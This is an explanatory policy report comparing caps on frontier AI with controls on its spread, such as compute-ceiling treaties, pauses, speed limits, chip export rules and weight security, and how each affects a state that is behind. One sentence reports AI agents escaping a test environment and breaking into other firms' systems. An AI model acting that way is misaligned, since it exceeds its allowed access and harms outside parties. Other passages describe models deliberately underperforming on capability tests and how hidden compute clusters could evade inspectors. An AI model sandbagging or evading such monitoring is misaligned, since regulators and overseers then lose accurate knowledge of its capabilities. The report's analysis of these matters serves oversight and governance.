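# Caps on frontier AI and controls on its spread, and how each looks to a state that is behind

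## What separates a cap on the AI frontier from a control on AI's spread?

Proposals to restrain artificial intelligence come in two main kinds, and people tend to call both a "slowdown." A cap on the frontier could be a treaty that forbids every country to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. American companies build the most capable models, so they would reach the limit early, and everyone else would have to stop at the same limit. A control on AI's spread could be a law that forbids American companies to sell advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies would then find it harder to build large models, while American companies would lose some customers but could still train whatever models they liked.

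Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. Restrictions on chip sales are already American policy, and Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that China has had to rely more on domestic alternatives to Nvidia's best chips.

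The treaty is a *frontier cap*, a limit on the most advanced AI development that also binds the state proposing it. The chip ban is a *spread control*, a measure that mainly slows others' access to AI or to the means of building it. The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work that extends them. It moves over time, so OpenAI's GPT-4, which was at the frontier when it came out in March 2023, is now far behind it even though the model hasn't changed.

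Whether a measure is a cap or a control matters most to a country that is behind. Here, the *leader* is the state whose laboratories are ahead, and a *follower* is a state whose laboratories are behind but advancing. In late 2026 the leader is the United States and the nearest follower is China, which is between six and nine months behind. CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, tested a leading Chinese model from June and rated it about level with an American model from the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). In November, Ahmed (2026) gave nine months as the upper end of the lag in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Most other states are further behind than China.

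### Compute, chips, weights and distillation

Training turns data into a working model, and *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). A training run of 10²³ FLOP, a one followed by 23 zeros, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025.

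More compute generally produces a more capable model, so people who want to limit capability often try to limit compute. But compute is an imperfect proxy, because better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. Capability can therefore keep rising under a fixed cap on FLOP, which is why Scher and colleagues also include restrictions on research in their treaty.

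All this arithmetic happens on *AI chips*, which are specialised processors. A frontier developer needs thousands of them, and sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Because chips are expensive, physical and made by few companies, a government can control them in a way that it can't control an idea. It can keep them out of a country, and it can gather them into known buildings and have inspectors check what they are being used for.

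Training produces the *model weights*, a list of hundreds of billions, sometimes trillions, of learned numbers. For practical purposes, this list is the model, so anyone who copies it can run the model without paying for the training, although they still need chips. Weights get out of a laboratory when somebody steals them, which *weight security* is meant to prevent, or when the laboratory publishes them. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. For example, CAISI's staff tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from a public website and running the model on their own servers, without using the Chinese company's service.

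*Distillation* is a way to acquire a model's abilities without its weights. A developer gives a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the outputs, and trains another model on them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese technology, treats distillation as part of what it calls "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to face less wind. Chinese laboratories also reuse efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, and they can buy specialised training data months later for much less money. If the essay is right, the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's, so knowing whom a measure targets isn't enough to work out how it will affect the gap between them.

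### Three questions to put to a proposal

1. Does it stop the proposer from doing something it would otherwise have done?
2. Does it apply at the same level to everyone?
3. Does it narrow, keep or widen the gap between leader and follower?

The first question separates caps from spread controls only if the "something" in it means AI development. An export ban costs American companies chip sales, but no American laboratory trains a smaller model because of it. Read strictly, giving up development is what makes a measure a frontier cap. The questions about levels and the gap distinguish one cap from another. A follower has good reason to care about both, since two caps can each bind the leader while only one leaves the follower free to catch up.

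For five common measures, with the leading state as proposer, the answers look roughly like this.

| Measure | Does the proposer give up AI development? | Same level for everyone? | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling set by treaty | Yes, if the ceiling is lower than what it would have trained | Yes | Narrows |
| Pause in which every state stops where it is | Yes | Same rule, unequal levels | Keeps |
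| Domestic speed limit | Yes | No, it binds one state | Narrows |
| Chip export controls | No | No, they fall on the buyers they name | Widens, or slows the narrowing |
| Weight security | No, though it costs money | Hardly applies: each laboratory guards its own | Keeps, by closing a shortcut |

The effect of a compute ceiling depends almost entirely on where it is set. Scher and colleagues would set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, prohibiting new training above that level but allowing people to keep using existing models. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled the American industry in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. China and the United States have both already exceeded the proposed ceiling, so both would have to stop training at that scale.

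Suppose the negotiators settled on 5 × 10²⁵ instead. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, which it marks as speculative, that ceiling would have ruled out OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) and Grok 4, but allowed Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba (1.5 × 10²⁵). The same limit would have applied to everyone, but of these three models only the two American ones would have exceeded it. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would have allowed all three and constrained nobody until someone planned a run large enough to reach it. "The same ceiling for all" can therefore mean a large sacrifice by the leader or none, so a follower weighing such an offer would want to see the number first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would require a sacrifice from the leader, listing among its costs that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

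The word *pause* is also ambiguous. If every state stops at the level it has already reached (a *freeze in place*), they all give up further progress, but the leader keeps its lead for as long as the freeze holds, and the follower loses the chance to catch up. If the leader stops alone, the follower can close the gap. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a purely American pause. People who argue for or against "a pause" without saying which kind they mean are often talking about different things.

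A *speed limit* slows the rate of advance without setting a final ceiling. A government might restrict how much compute its laboratories use or how far they let AI systems automate AI research. If the United States enacts such a limit alone, it slows American laboratories but not Chinese ones. The limit is a frontier cap by the test of what the proposer gives up, but it fails the test of equal treatment about as badly as a chip ban does. The difference is that a chip ban burdens the rival, while this limit burdens the proposer. The gap between the two countries ought to narrow, though ChinaTalk argues that it would narrow less than most people expect, because Chinese laboratories are short of chips and learn a good deal from American models.

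### Measures that are a bit of both

Weight security is hard to place in the table. It applies to the leader's own laboratories and costs them money, so a government that imposed it could truthfully say it was regulating its own industry. But it doesn't limit what those laboratories may train. It denies the follower the chance to steal their models, so in its effect it belongs with the spread controls. The motive need not be rivalry, since a laboratory worried about criminals would want much the same protections as one worried about a foreign intelligence service.

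Delayed release is harder to classify as either a cap or a spread control. ChinaTalk considers a rule under which laboratories keep building but hold each new model back longer for safety testing before public release. The companies would forgo some revenue, but capabilities inside the laboratories would keep growing at the same rate, so ChinaTalk does not count the rule as slowing AI. Meanwhile, the follower would have to wait longer for a new model to learn from. ChinaTalk guesses that the rule would preserve the American lead and might even widen it. A domestic safety regulation adopted with no thought of China could therefore act partly as a spread control.

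Export controls on chips can serve either purpose. They are the standard example of a spread control, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted also uses them to support a cap. Members would restrict sales of AI chips, and of the inputs for making them, so that nobody could escape the cap by building a laboratory outside the agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a design for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, also lists export controls among the ways to carry out a pause. In such a regime, a chip control protects a cap that the seller has also accepted, whereas without the cap the seller is restricting only others. The customs paperwork might be identical in both cases, so classifying a chip control requires checking whether the seller's own laboratories are keeping to a cap.

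Actual proposals tend to combine caps with controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for AI companies to pace their development and for tighter limits on chips, chipmaking equipment, remote access to data centres and the theft of weights. Kumari reports that Amodei expects these limits to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Several people in Washington told Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. It seems best to ask the three questions about each part of such a proposal separately, then ask about the gap again for the whole, because a modest limit on the pace of development combined with severe chip controls could leave the follower further behind than it would have been with neither.

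Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China "far ahead of everyone else". It estimates that since 2022 the United States has taken 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries together. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with one each from Britain, France and Canada. A country that produces one notable model a year or none is hardly even a follower, so a cap on frontier AI would not stop it from doing anything it could otherwise do. A shortage of chips, however, might hurt it immediately.

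To a state that is behind, even the most even-handed cap looks partly like a spread control. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose applies one ceiling to every member, but its governing council would begin with only two seats, for the United States and China. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. States that stayed out would face export controls and possibly sanctions, and Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to be able to suppress rival development wherever it threatened the agreement. They want the treaty to reach this far because some third party would probably get to the same point in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. They also suggest offering reluctant states security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, in return for joining.

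## How do caps, pauses and speed limits work, and do they bind the state that proposes them?

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty as private researchers, and the other main texts on limiting frontier AI come from non-profits, bloggers and employees of AI companies. No government has endorsed any of them. To judge whether such a text would bind the state that proposes it, one has to suppose that the United States proposed it to other countries, then work out what American laboratories would have to stop doing and for how long.

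Frontier caps include freezes in place, speed limits and the *level cap*, which sets one ceiling for everyone, such as the treaty's maximum amount of training compute. You can't reliably tell a proposal's form from its name, as the most famous "pause" shows.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly, but the laboratories did not pause.

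The letter proposed a level cap, set at the level OpenAI, the leading company, had already reached with GPT-4. For six months, OpenAI would have had to stop training more powerful systems, while laboratories with weaker ones, in America or elsewhere, could have kept advancing until they matched GPT-4. The letter gave no figure in FLOP and no definition of "powerful", so borderline cases would have been hard to settle.

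### A treaty with its ceiling far below the frontier

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a worldwide moratorium. Two years later, Scher and colleagues wrote a much fuller draft, with fifteen articles and commentary on each. The later draft's limits on training are as follows.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may go ahead without approval |
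| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned compute beforehand, uses only methods on an approved list, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling is about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, and a five-hundredth of its estimate for Grok 4. American laboratories would therefore have to give up all their current frontier training runs. American and Chinese laboratories would also each need the other country's consent for medium-sized runs, because either country's inspectors may refuse them.

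Under the treaty, people could keep using the models they already had. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their developers had published the weights, which nobody could take back. The treaty is therefore a level cap on new training, but it works more like a freeze in place for existing models, since a laboratory that already has a better model keeps it.

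A limit on training is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, move it into a declared facility, and enter it in a register with its location, type and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. The number sixteen comes from the training limits. On optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴.

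Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The governing council could also limit total chip production. This is meant to prevent *breakout*, in which a party leaves or breaks an agreement and quickly returns to forbidden development. A country that has stockpiled chips can return much faster.

The treaty also restricts research. Members would have to stop work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The research ban may be the most restrictive term for an American laboratory, because a company that lost only its large training runs could still look for better ways to use small ones.

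States that stayed out would find it very hard to get AI chips or the machines for making them. If one of them built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), or prepared to, the draft would allow members to take "Protective Actions". These start with sanctions where time allows and can go as far as cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

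A state may withdraw from the treaty with twelve months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect it to last, potentially for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

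On paper, the draft would bind the United States more tightly than any other text in this field, but enforcing it against the United States would be harder. The council decides by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block a finding that it had broken the rules or a surprise inspection on its own soil. To deal with this, the draft has both countries run their own intelligence efforts and gives each of them everything the inspectors learn. If one of the two cheated, the other would have to respond largely on its own authority. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger device, switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, but they leave it out of the draft.

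They also sketch a gradual route to the treaty. In the early stages the two governments would set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their systems and notify each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them. The timing matters to anyone judging an offer, because the ceiling takes effect only in the fourth stage, and until then the leader would give up some secrecy but no development.

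### Freezes and speed limits written for one country

The clearest proposal for a freeze is American and covers only the US. *How to pace the US frontier* is a set of draft rules published a week after the employees' letter of July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In its simplest option, the government would order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the pause is to make companies use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers, which is called *inference*. They would keep their revenue but be unable to train models. Each company would stay at its current level, with no fixed end date, until the government had a more flexible rule ready.

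Some progress would continue during a pause. Companies could generate training data to use afterwards, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

Speed limits are the more flexible rules. One would require a company to spend perhaps 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The company would also have to publish its safety research, with limited exceptions. The AI Futures Project favours publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but a company has little reason to pass off one as the other if it must share its discoveries with every competitor. When the group modelled the rule, it assumed that companies would still label some capability research as safety research, enough to double the 5%.

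Another version would let companies use AI to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is aimed at the feedback loop in which each model helps developers build the next one faster. According to the group's modelling, the rule would allow faster progress than the compute shares would at lower levels of capability, and slower progress at higher levels, where the group thinks extra time is worth most.

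All these rules bind only American companies. The AI Futures Project would prefer to make domestic limits international as early as possible. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the scenario, explains that each government would regulate its own companies and all of them would check on one another. Development would continue until systems outperformed top human experts at almost every mental task, then pause. The leader would give up speed for some years but could still build models far more capable than today's, which Scher and colleagues would forbid.

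*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a much lighter speed limit, under which laboratories everywhere would space out their frontier releases but could speed up again if the other side did. Release dates are public, so almost anyone could check compliance. But a laboratory could comply while still improving its internal models quickly, so the limit may not slow the leader's development at all. A follower that could see only the releases might reasonably suspect this.

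### A ban without a number, and a request for tools

The two texts with the most public support have the fewest terms. The Future of Life Institute published its second famous appeal on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that its supporters ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among them. More than 71,000 people have now signed the appeal.

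The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement names no country, so the ban presumably covers everyone. The ban is a level cap based on ability, set above any system that now exists.

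What the leader would give up depends on what counts as "development". If it means only the final step, American laboratories could carry on as they are until they reached that step. If it means any work that leads there, they might have to stop at once. Scher and colleagues chose the broad reading for their treaty because nobody knows which training run would take the final step. The Statement doesn't specify which reading applies or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

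The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that its signatories include senior executives. The signatories ask the American government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason is that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, while each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

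The open letter from frontier lab employees binds nobody. It sets no level for a cap and no duration for a pause, and laboratories could keep their current plans even if its requests were granted in full. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this lack of commitment its main strength, since people could sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it was still "softpedaling", and doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentions would help much against machines that improve themselves.

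To a foreign government, the letter is evidence that many people inside the leading laboratories want the option of a slowdown, but much weaker evidence that the United States would accept a limit. By one count that thezvi reproduces, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's workforce and 3% of OpenAI's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company was forced to pause its own training that month after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into other firms' systems. In September a group of state lawmakers went further than the letter, in a statement carried by the New York State Assembly (2026), and called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately. That agreement would have been between companies and would not have bound any government.

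### Checking that others comply

For any limit on compute, inspectors need to know how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are doing.

Counting chips is the easiest part. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. These companies' sales records show roughly how many chips exist and who bought them. Scher and colleagues concede that China's own supply chain already produces some notable AI chips, and outsiders would find those harder to count.

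How easy the chips are to find depends on how many are in one place. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it is large and draws a lot of power. Intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues call the prospects unclear at 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100s would pass the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. A country could therefore break the rule with a cluster that might well escape notice, but the resulting model would be no larger than many that already exist. Matching the compute behind Grok 4 would take the same cluster about sixteen years, and a cluster of 10,000 chips about a year and a half. A serious attempt to overtake the frontier would therefore need the kind of site that intelligence services can find, at least with present methods.

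The summary of *AI 2040* makes a similar case for its own plan. It argues that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars, and that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. The last point depends on the open projects being allowed to advance. If a treaty held them at a low ceiling, a secret project would only have to reach that fixed level to catch up.

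Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to learn what the chips are doing. They can measure a site's power use, heat and network traffic, install cameras that reveal tampering, and rerun a sample of the work the operator declared. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could also fit slow cables that allow inference but prevent training. If none of this gave enough confidence, the chips would have to be switched off.

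Chips that report on their own use would make many of these visits unnecessary, but the technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues estimate that it will take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant recent progress. Until then, inspectors need to work on site, and military and intelligence services are unlikely to welcome them. The treaty would allow lighter inspection at sensitive sites, which is probably necessary to get anyone to sign, but a rival would worry most about those sites.

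Limits on how companies divide their compute need a different sort of inspector. The AI Futures Project wants outside auditors with access much like an employee's, who could check whether compute declared as serving customers was really used for that. The government would support them with interviews and whistleblower protection. An American regulator could demand this of an American company, but it is harder to imagine Chinese auditors getting that access to OpenAI, or American auditors getting it to DeepSeek.

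It is hardest to tell what a permitted model is being used for. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought that running existing AIs would not obviously contribute much to AI research, so inspectors only needed to watch for new training. The employees' letter suggests that this has changed in less than a year. If a finished model can do AI research, a data centre that seems to be running it for ordinary purposes may be using it for the development that inspectors are there to prevent. Scher and colleagues warned that delay would bring this problem, and that checking might become impossible.

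### Better algorithms under a fixed ceiling

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a ceiling of C would therefore allow a developer to reach abilities that take C × 3ᵗ today. After three years, for example, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips that needed sixteen years to match Grok 4 would then need about seven months.

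Progress can also come in jumps, which would give inspectors less warning than a gradual trend. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

The treaty allows the ceiling to be lowered as methods improve. Its technical staff would test permitted models to see how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute. Their director could change the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the council would have to agree. But the size of cluster that needs monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate. The threshold would fall from sixteen H100s to five after a year and to about one after two and a half years. Before long, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if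 it were possible.

Scher and colleagues propose limits on research, a kind of rule they call "normally a bad idea", to slow progress in algorithms. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the organisations most likely to cheat. This might well slow progress, since much of it comes from large teams with a lot of chips. It would probably work less well against a few researchers with ordinary computers and a new idea, and Scher and colleagues admit that such small efforts could escape detection. A compute ceiling without limits on research would probably be effective for a few years. Adding the limits might make it last longer, but how much longer would depend on compliance with them, which is the hardest part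 of the treaty to check.

### Measuring the frontier

The other technical objection is that there is no agreed way to measure what a cap would limit. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI models, argued in a ChinaTalk discussion in September 2026 that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred to talk of "pacing" rather than a "pause". The speed of self-improvement is even less settled, and the employees concede in their letter that it is hard to predict how much automated research will accelerate progress.

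One reply is to build a better measure. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The group would keep some tests private so that companies couldn't prepare for them. A company might still train its models to do badly on purpose, but the group thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can do, and by searching the company's records for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

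Regulators can also limit something that inspectors can count, and accept that it only roughly tracks capability. Scher and colleagues chose this approach. They would rather limit abilities directly, but no one can tell with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it, and waiting until afterwards may be too late. The nine-month rule on research tools takes the same approach, because it needs no measure of the frontier. The rule barely slows research when AI is improving slowly, since a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one, but it slows research a great deal when AI is improving very fast and the old model is far behind. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as using AI for research, but they wouldn't have to agree on how quickly AI was improving.

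The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly rather than capability, for example by requiring each company to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors. If run well, this system would let companies move quickly when that was safe and make them stop when it wasn't. But it depends on risk estimates about which reasonable experts differ by large factors, and the group acknowledges that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it. The problem is worse between two rival governments, because each would have to trust assessors who could halt its own laboratories while letting the other's continue.

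## How do controls on chips, model weights and distillation work, and what do they deny to others?

Caps on frontier AI need rivals to agree on terms and let inspectors in, but a government can impose controls on its spread by itself. The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022 through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, but has mostly left control of model weights and outputs to the companies that own them.

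### Which chips need a licence

Under the American rules, a seller must apply for a licence to sell advanced chips to China, and the Bureau can refuse it, grant it or attach conditions. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Chips can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the multiplication corrects for this. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores nearly 16,000. The main threshold is 4,800, just under the score of the older A100.

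Under the October 2022 rule, whether a chip needed a licence also depended on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so needed no licence. DeepSeek has said it trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test, and these chips needed a licence too.

A country that can't buy chips can try to make them, so the controls also cover chipmaking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the limits on chipmaking equipment that the Bureau had introduced a year earlier. In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A month later, the Bureau's *Implementation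 of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories that make chips to other companies' designs to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. Without that presumption, a Chinese company might design a powerful chip and order it from Taiwan through an intermediary.

Most of these transactions take place outside the United States. The Bureau claims authority over many foreign-made chips because they were made with American technology or equipment. It also regulates *re-exports*, in which a buyer in one country sends the chips on to another. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that before November 2026, sellers needed licences to ship chips to about 40 countries, and to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

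The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Squire Patton Boggs describes the aims of the December 2024 rules more broadly, as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its efforts to build its own chip industry. These purposes differ, but they are hard to separate because the same H100 can train a model for a weapons laboratory or an online shop, and a customs officer can't tell which. A rule that reliably kept such chips from the Chinese army would also keep most of them from Chinese businesses.

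### The Diffusion Rule and its middle tier

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. It sorted countries into tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Well over a hundred countries fell in between, and each could import chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s over three years, or twice that if its government reached an agreement with Washington. Large American cloud companies could build more than the national quota allowed, but they could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and had to keep at least half in the United States.

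The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send a model's weights abroad if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Published weights were exempt, since anyone could already download them. By Epoch AI's estimates, the control would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5.

The middle tier included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so the rule divided the EU's single market. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day the Biden administration announced it. They said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk, and that Europeans should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The rule would have capped Poland's data centres even though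 Washington had not accused the country of any wrongdoing. The cap was meant partly to stop chips from leaking to China and partly to keep the largest clusters in the places the United States trusted most.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says that industry, partners and allies had protested against the rule. The Bureau repeated part of their complaint when it announced the withdrawal, saying the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one.

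Meanwhile, American policy towards China itself went back and forth, and the control on one powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, came to work more like a quota with a fee than a refusal to sell. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the thresholds, and a few months later it allowed sales again. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau changed its policy to match in January 2026, so that it would judge applications for chips of this class case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a seller could ship to China at most half as much computing power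 as it had sold at home.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them. From about 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to data centres that served Chinese customers remotely, though it suggests that some of the chips also ended up in China. The rules barred exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't expressly mention selling computing time to such a company.

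The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, replaces the Diffusion Rule. Suppliers now need a licence to provide controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that later starts serving Chinese customers on this scale also needs a licence, even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

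At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their treaty, 750 H100s would take about two months to do the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 and more than twenty years to do that behind Grok 4. Without a licence, Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips for plenty of ordinary research, but far too few for a frontier training run. The threshold probably restricts training more than inference, because a company can run copies of a finished model at several unconnected sites.

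The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it fears. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also commits the United States to promoting "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

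Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless they are going to companies with American headquarters. The Bureau cites the risk that chips will leak from these countries to China. All five were in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier and had escaped its quota before the licence requirement came in. The Bureau has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says exports to the United Arab Emirates need licences too, and predicts immediate disruption for some chip designers in Israel.

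The Bureau maintains that renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, and that the new rule only makes this explicit. The *Toaster* article mocks this claim, and Morrison Foerster calls it "contestable". If the Bureau is right, many data centres in Southeast Asia broke the law for three years while the Bureau did little to stop them. Operators that want to continue have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau will consider their applications case by case, so some of the business may survive.

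### Guarding model weights

The standard work on protecting weights from theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attacker the laboratory should be able to withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
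| 2 | A competent professional looking for easy targets |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious employee |
| 4 | A leading state's intelligence service in a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

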